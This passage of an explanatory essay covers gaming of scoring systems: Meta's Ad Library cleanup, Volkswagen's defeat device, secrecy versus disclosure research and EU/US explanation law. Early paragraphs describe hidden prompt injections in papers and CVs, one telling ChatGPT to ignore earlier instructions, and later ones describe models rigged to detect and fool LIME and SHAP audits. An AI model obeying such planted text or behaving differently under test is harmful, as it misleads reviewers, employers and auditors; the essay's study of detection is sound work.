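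For its 2026 conference, ICML itself hid instructions in the submitted papers that told language models to include particular phrases in their reviews. The phrases came from a long list, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to write them by chance. The organisers found them in reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. Many authors have to review other papers to submit their own. The method catches only people who give the model the whole file and don't read the result carefully.

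Before chatbots, job applicants hid keywords from the job advertisement in their CVs, in white text, so that screening software would find them. Some now hide instructions for the software. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on one CV with text telling ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and describe the applicant as exceptionally well qualified.

The newspaper reported two estimates of how often applicants try to trick AI screening of CVs, and they differ by a factor of ten. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, said it found hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, or roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which supplies hiring software, estimated that 1% of the CVs it handled in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The companies deal with different applicants and may count different things, since hidden text includes the older trick of adding keywords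 as well as instructions to the AI. Neither figure measures how many applicants got an interview because of a trick.

Some recruiters reject any applicant whose CV contains hidden text. This rule is simple to enforce because software can compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page. The same comparison would protect an AI reviewer of papers from hidden instructions, whatever their wording.

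### Meta's Ad Library

In the cases so far, the people being scored, or others acting for them, did the gaming. The best-documented case of a provider gaming a test of its own system is Meta's treatment of its Ad Library. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened the library in 2018 as a public database of the ads on its platforms, searchable by keyword.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about the large number of scam ads, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. They searched Meta's Ad Library to see how well the company was dealing with these ads, a method one Meta document called a "simple test". Meta feared that Japan would soon force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

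Reuters obtained a collection of internal Meta documents and described the company's response in December 2025. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints the investigation. According to the documents, Meta's staff did the following:

1. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library.
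2. They ran the same searches themselves, again and again.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.

Staff called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. They wrote that they wanted to make problematic ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". According to one memo, within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator from Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, but the documents don't establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

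Meta then used the tactic elsewhere as part of a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled a list of keywords for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". The playbook also advised offering voluntary verification first and asking regulators for more time.

Meta also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so searches no longer returned scam ads it had already blocked unless the user changed that setting. Each new search also made Meta's systems recheck the ads it returned and remove any that broke the rules. Managers considered removing keyword search but expected regulators to object.

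Only ads that appear in somebody's search get the second check, so looking for scam ads changes what there is to find. The more often regulators repeat a search, the less its results resemble the ads that ordinary users see.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading. He pointed out that the company was also removing them from its platforms, and said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen 50% in the past year, and denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

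Stone is right that every deletion removed a real ad, so the tactic did some good. But the regulators were using their searches to judge all the scam ads on the platforms, including those their keywords missed. If there are 10,000 scam ads and the usual searches find 500, deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scam ads, but the regulators see a fall of 100%. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". The fall in users' reports is separate evidence of improvement, but it comes from Meta and also depends on how willing people are to report scams.

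Reuters gives no figure for the change in the total number of scam ads in Japan. It reports that when verification became compulsory in Taiwan and Singapore, Meta's own tests showed an immediate drop in scam ads of up to 29%. Taiwan's government credits its stricter regulations, its own scanning system and other measures with falls of 96% in investment scams and 94% in impersonation scams. Part of the problem moved to other countries, where Meta's systems showed users the blocked ads.

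Meta estimated that introducing verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $7.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Cleaning up the results for a list of searches cost far less and did more to improve the number regulators were watching.

The regulators chose the searches themselves, but Meta could predict them. The regulators could have made their test harder to game by varying their keywords unpredictably, or by collecting the ads that volunteers saw in their own feeds and checking how many were scams.

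### What happened after the Meta documents came out

The Ad Library tactic soon appeared in lawsuits. In April 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit, sued Meta in Washington, D.C. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the complaint, Meta removed scam ads only from the results that regulators viewed. This conflicts with Reuters' account, in which staff deleted the ads for everyone.

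Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May. In its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), the county acknowledges that Meta removed some problematic ads but alleges that the cleaner results were misleading. It wants penalties, repayment of people's losses and a court order to change Meta's conduct. Both suits rely heavily on Reuters' reporting, so they add legal pressure but do not independently confirm the facts. Meta replied, according to *Fortune* (2026), that Reuters "distorts our motives" and that the company had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025.

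In July 2026, Japan's communications ministry found that Meta, Google, X and two other companies had failed to publish all the information the law requires about how they handle harmful content. In its *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026), the ministry told them to correct and republish the information by 31 August or, if that was technically difficult, to make the corrections in the following year's publication.

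Two weeks later, Japanese authorities came back to the measure that Meta had hoped to avoid. They asked five social-media operators, including Meta, to strengthen their checks on advertisers' identities, according to MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026). The request did not make verification compulsory, but the companies had until 16 October to report in writing on their measures and on the number of fraudulent ads they had removed. The number of ads removed is a doubtful measure of success, since it can rise because a company is working harder or because it has more scams to remove.

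On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the Commission said it had found millions of deceptive ads, which had appeared on users' screens billions of times. The Commission accused Meta of failing to assess the risk properly, detect the fake accounts behind the ads, and give users adequate ways to report them. Smalley's *European Commission* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that Meta "failed to learn from previous experiences", because the risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments.

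Meta rejected the findings and can still respond before the final decision. The largest possible fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 figures. The charges announced so far concern the scam ads themselves and do not depend on whether Meta altered a regulator's search results.

### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent for a product that behaves differently when it detects a test. Engineers wrote the software by hand, without machine learning. It monitored steering, speed, air pressure and engine running time, which follow a known pattern in a laboratory emissions test. When the readings matched that pattern, the car used its pollution controls fully. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed.

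Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. US regulators publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

A lender could do something similar with Slack and colleagues' two-rule model, which gives harmless answers when it detects the altered records that LIME and SHAP use. Researchers built all the rigged models described earlier as demonstrations, so those models show that the method works, but not how often companies use it.

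A deployed model built to fool LIME or SHAP would be much harder to uncover than Volkswagen's cheating was. Anyone could buy one of Volkswagen's cars and test it on the road, but a lender's customers can't query its model themselves. Often the provider runs LIME or SHAP itself and passes on the results. Outsiders then see the decisions on real applicants, which the deception doesn't change, and explanations that look normal. The only direct evidence is the model's answers to the invented records that LIME and SHAP generate, and these may never leave the company.

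An investigator who did get access might find that the model treats unrealistic records differently but still be unable to prove deception. Many legitimate systems send unusual inputs to a simple fallback rule or a human, because a complex model's predictions are unreliable for them. To tell whether a fallback rule was a precaution or was meant to deceive, the investigator would need evidence of its purpose, such as design notes or staff messages. Reuters had documents like these for Meta, and without them the deletions would have looked like ordinary enforcement.

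A company that can simply choose a flattering explanation also has little reason to write a second decision rule that a whistleblower could expose.

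## Secrecy, disclosure and the law

Providers often keep a scoring rule secret because they expect people to game it. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) report an example of this fear in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*. In late 2016 they interviewed 27 people who worked on machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries. One of them, a contractor developing predictive policing software for a large city, said that people in his sector worried about criminal gangs applying for passports. A gang might "send nine guinea pigs through the application process" and accept their arrest so that a tenth applicant could find a reliable way past the checks. His example was hypothetical and did not involve his own software.

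The gang in this story can find a way around the rule even if nobody publishes it. Suppose 80% of the possible approaches trigger an alert. Ten different attempts then have an 89% chance of including one that doesn't, and the gang can repeat that one for as long as the rule stays the same. Secrecy does make the search risky, since it may lead to nine arrests before the gang finds an approach that works. A loan applicant risks much less by testing a secret rule. Another application lowers her score by 15 points, which she regains after six months.

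*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports that most of the interviewees' worries about gaming were pre-emptive and did not come from experience with deployed systems. Some worried about gaming by their own colleagues. One tax agency hid its model's risk indicators from its auditors, in case they used the indicators instead of the model's results to choose whom to investigate. By contrast, prison services in Britain and the Netherlands published the weights of their models for predicting reoffending.

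### How secrecy can increase errors

People who can't see a rule guess it from advice online or from the decisions their friends received. Even a good guess can cause many errors. The school in the earlier example set its bar at 120 books to admit families with 101 or more, since each could afford up to 19 extra. Suppose the school hides the bar and families guess 118. The real bar and the guess give different results only for families that own 118 or 119 books. But families with 101 to 117 books buy only enough to reach 118, and those with 118 or 119 buy nothing. The school therefore rejects every family that started with 101 to 119 books, though it chose the bar to admit them.

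A guess that is too high does less damage here. If families guess 125, those with 101 to 105 books give up, and many others buy more books than they need.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure this effect as the "price of opacity":

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f).$$

Here $f$ is the provider's rule and $\hat f$ is people's guess at it. The first term is the share of people whom $f$ classifies wrongly when they respond to their guess, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, hiding the rule causes more errors than publishing it.

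In this model, hiding a rule can turn acceptances into refusals but never the reverse. That helps if the published rule accepts too many people. But if the published rule is wrong about 5% of people, hiding it can correct at most those 5%. If hiding it changes the outcome for 19% of people, at least 14% go from a right decision to a wrong one, and the error rate rises by at least 9 percentage points. In general, hiding the rule is certain to raise the error rate if the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

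Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper to simulate a lender that keeps its decision rule secret. The lender used the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, which accounts for gaming by people who know the rule, while each applicant learned about the rule from a sample of past decisions. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still raised it by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 decisions.

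Small samples also led the lender to refuse roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved under a published rule. One applicant already qualified for a loan, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion from their cases, changed her features and was refused.

People with few contacts have fewer examples to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues in which some groups see fewer useful examples than others, which makes the outcomes unfair.

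These results depend on the lender having chosen its rule as if applicants would know it, then hidden it from them. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses could adjust its rule to them. The simulated applicants also responded exactly as the theory assumes, but with real people in the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosure made even the robust rule less accurate. Secrecy can therefore reduce or preserve accuracy, depending on how well people guess the rule and how the provider has prepared for their responses.

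### How disclosure can help an employer

Disclosure can also help by making an easily faked signal worthless. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compares a secret hiring algorithm with a published one. Strong candidates produce more than their wage and weak ones less, but the employer can't tell them apart directly. Its algorithm uses two features. One is education, which makes people more productive and which strong candidates can acquire more easily. The other, such as wearing glasses, happens to be more common among strong candidates and takes almost no effort to fake.

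While an employer's hiring algorithm is secret, candidates know that education counts but can't guess that wearing glasses does too. Once the employer publishes the algorithm, everybody wears glasses and the feature stops being useful.

Suppose, consistent with the paper's assumptions, that half of 100 candidates are strong, half are weak, and the wage is 10. A strong worker produces 15 and a weak one nothing, and education adds 4 to either worker's output. Education costs a strong candidate 5 and a weak one 12. Before any gaming, 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones wear glasses.

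| | Secret algorithm | Published algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an education | Nobody | The 50 strong candidates |
| Who gets hired | 40 strong, 10 weak | 50 strong |
| Employer's profit | 100 | 450 |
| Candidates' wages minus education costs | 500 | 250 |

Under secrecy, a strong candidate who doesn't study has an 80% chance of a job worth 10, which is worth 8 on average. Studying would leave her with 10 − 5 = 5, so she doesn't study. Publication removes the advantage of wearing glasses, so education becomes the only way to stand out. Weak candidates don't study, because it would leave them with 10 − 12 = −2.

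Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the employer prefers disclosure, disclosure benefits the employer at the candidates' expense, although in some settings both sides gain.

The result reverses if education is too expensive. If it cost a strong candidate 11, nobody would study under either policy. A secret algorithm would still earn the employer 100. If the employer published the algorithm, it could no longer tell candidates apart. The average candidate would produce 7.5 for a wage of 10, so the employer would hire nobody and earn nothing.

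The model also assumes that candidates can't fake an education or discover the secret feature. Disclosure helps the employer only when it pushes people towards something the employer values.

### Hidden rules that keep changing

Many providers update their rules, so people may respond to rules that no longer apply. University applicants, for example, may know last year's cut-off but not this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a long series of decisions in which people respond to a weighted average of all past rules. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the latest past rule has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

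Shao and colleagues compare how many mistakes the decision-maker makes in the worst case with and without publishing each rule. In some settings, hiding the rules multiplies the mistakes by about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In others it multiplies them by about $k$, the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same set of features.

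The factor involving $\gamma$ arises because corrections take effect slowly. If the decision-maker introduces a better rule and keeps it, that rule makes up more than half of the average only after seven rounds. Until then, people mostly aim at the old rules.

The factor $k$ arises because the decision-maker sees only the features people end up with. When it publishes the rule, someone who can't get accepted has no reason to change her features, so the decision-maker sees her real ones. When it hides the rule, she may change them anyway, because an old rule made the change look worthwhile. If 20 kinds of applicant could have ended up with the same features, the decision-maker learns much less from a mistake about one of them.

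These are worst-case results for methods that don't use randomness, and average performance could be much better. They also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it and responded to it. Secrecy makes little difference when a provider keeps one rule for years, because people have time to learn it.

### Which features people can game

Whether disclosure leads to gaming also depends on the features in the rule. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that disclosure adds a serious risk only if a feature is a loose proxy for the real criterion, people can change it easily enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the change leads to wrong decisions because it doesn't make those people more deserving.

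In their example, a software company choosing whom to interview could look at applicants' subscriptions to computer magazines or their grades in software engineering courses.

| Question | Magazine subscriptions | Course grades |
|---|---|---|
| How closely does it track engineering skill? | Loosely | Fairly closely |
| How easily can applicants alter it? | By paying for a subscription | By studying, or by forging a record that the company can check |
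| Does altering it lead to wrong decisions? | Yes, unskilled applicants look skilled | Usually not, because studying makes them better engineers |

If the company disclosed that it looks at subscriptions, applicants would buy magazines, whereas disclosing that it looks at grades would encourage them to study. Cofone and Strandburg therefore recommend replacing loose proxies, such as subscriptions, instead of hiding them, unless the replacement costs too much.

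A loose proxy is also safe to disclose if the people it judges can't alter it. Suppose a shop prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. Short applicants who learn this can't grow taller, but they can point out that they may be quicker at filling the lower shelves. Similarly, if a parole algorithm predicts rearrest when the parole board cares about violent crime, prisoners can't exploit the substitution, but the public can object to it only if it is disclosed.

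Cofone and Strandburg also think that a provider can often list its features safely if it keeps the weights secret, and that complex models are hard to game because people must change many features together. But people can game an easily changed feature without knowing its weight, as long as they know which direction helps. Our applicant can wait six months without knowing how many points she loses for each application. Even if the model is complex, a counterfactual explanation can give her a combination of changes to make.

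### Secrecy that suits the provider

A provider's argument for secrecy sounds better when its rule is easier to game. A provider that uses loose proxies can therefore cite a real risk of gaming to justify secrecy that also hides how poor its rule is. Cofone and Strandburg expect decision-makers who benefit from secrecy to exaggerate the risk.

In 2026 Cofone and Strandburg developed this argument further, treating public bodies, and to some extent private lenders and employers, as agents who make decisions on the public's behalf but also have interests of their own. A lender may want to save money on testing, and an official may want to avoid blame. Claims about gaming can protect those interests, so Cofone and Strandburg say regulators should not accept such claims at face value.

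Two proposed warning signs are that a system makes one type of mistake much more often than the other, and that its errors fall more heavily on some groups. A provider can disclose the system's error rates without telling applicants how to raise their scores or showing competitors how the model works.

Suppose a lender refuses 20% of the applicants who would have repaid but approves only 2% of those who would default. The lender bears the cost of bad loans, while the applicants bear most of the cost of wrong refusals. Or suppose it refuses 10% of the men who would have repaid and 30% of the women who would have. Either pattern would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure. The lender could rebut the presumption in the first case by showing, for example, that one default wipes out the profit on ten good loans.

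These errors are hard to measure. A lender learns which of its borrowers default, but not how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to estimate the number or lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. The provider also supplies the figures, so it could choose a flattering sample, a problem covered in the section on auditors.

### Details for regulators but not applicants

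Eli Talbert, a data scientist for the US Special Operations Command writing in a personal capacity, takes gaming more seriously. *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, sets out his distinction between two kinds of disclosure. "Audit transparency" gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes. "Operational transparency" shows the decision criteria to the people the system scores.

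Talbert would restrict disclosure to regulators when three conditions hold together:

- People have strong incentives to improve their scores.
- They have the technical ability to work out how inputs affect decisions.
- What the algorithm measures differs from what it is meant to achieve.

He considers credit scoring and search rankings to be clear examples, and he argues that people adapt faster than institutions can adjust their algorithms.

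His conditions leave out whether people can change the inputs. A rule based on age and past convictions could meet all three conditions, yet publishing it would give people little to exploit. If people can already work out how inputs affect decisions, as his test requires, secrecy may also protect the rule less than the provider hopes.

Talbert accepts that his approach makes decisions harder to contest. A regulator with access to the whole model may see that it works well on average and never look at an individual applicant's file. If that file contains someone else's missed payments, the applicant is the person most likely to notice, but only if the lender tells her that missed payments counted. Talbert would still tell people that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and give them a way to challenge the result. Being told that the algorithm used "payment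 history" might be enough for her to find the mistake, but it would not show her that she would still have been refused if her file had correctly recorded one missed payment.

Some people argue for public disclosure because regulators may fail to act. Talbert would instead strengthen the regulators by letting independent auditors inspect private models and requiring providers to report large differences between groups. He would also give approved researchers access in secure facilities, as the US Census Bureau does with confidential data. His approach depends on regulators being able to interpret what they receive, and a provider may still show them something different from what its customers face.

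The two positions are easier to combine than they look, because Cofone and Strandburg also favour giving different information to different people. A tiered scheme might work like this:

| Recipient | What they receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What the algorithm predicts, the sources of its data, error rates by group | Very little that applicants can exploit |
| The person scored | Her own data, the main reasons, a change that would have altered the decision | Gaming of features that are easy to change |
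| Regulators, auditors and approved researchers | The model, its training data, records of real decisions | Leaks, and false or selected material from the provider |

Keeping exact weights in the last tier also makes it harder for competitors to copy the model. The hardest choice is how much to tell the person scored, since the detail that helps her contest a decision may also help her game the next one. If she can change a feature only by becoming a safer borrower, the lender has little reason to hide it.

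### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to access data about them. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency may therefore owe an explanation even when a bank makes the final choice.

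The Court explained what this right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The Court ruled that she could demand an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

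The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, so an invented reason would not comply. But the ruling doesn't prescribe a method or a minimum level of faithfulness, so a provider can still choose among several defensible explanations, which is the problem Bordt and colleagues describe.

The ruling also limits secrecy. A company that claims its explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer receives. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion of trade secrets from the right of access.

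The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 covers what the company that builds a system must tell the organisation that uses it, the "deployer". The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". This explicit accuracy requirement applies to the instructions a bank receives, not to the explanation an applicant receives.

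Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer used the system's output to make a decision that seriously affects her, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions in which a human takes part, unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated ones, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require explanations to be correct. A false explanation could hardly be meaningful, but courts have yet to settle how closely an explanation must match the model.

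Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it kept its original date. But its present effect is uncertain because the amendments also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

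The Digital Services Act, the law behind the European Commission's case against Meta, places further duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for a yearly independent audit, give approved researchers access to data and, on request, explain to regulators how their algorithms work. The Commission can fine a platform up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for answering a formal request with incorrect or misleading information, but someone first has to discover that the answer is false.

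### What American lenders must tell applicants

US law has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

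Of these laws, the regulation requires accuracy most clearly, in its official commentary. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must name any factor that was a main reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter that says only "missed payments" can comply without telling her how many she would have to avoid.

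A lender has some choice over which reasons an accurate notice gives. Under the commentary, it may find the main reasons in a scoring system by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just reached the cut-off. Compared with all applicants, our applicant loses 60 points on missed payments and 40 on income. Suppose that people who just reach 375 earn £45,000 on average and have 1.5 missed payments and three recent applications. Compared with them, she loses 60 points on income and only 20 on missed payments. If the letter names a single reason, the lender's choice of method determines whether that reason is her income or her missed payments.
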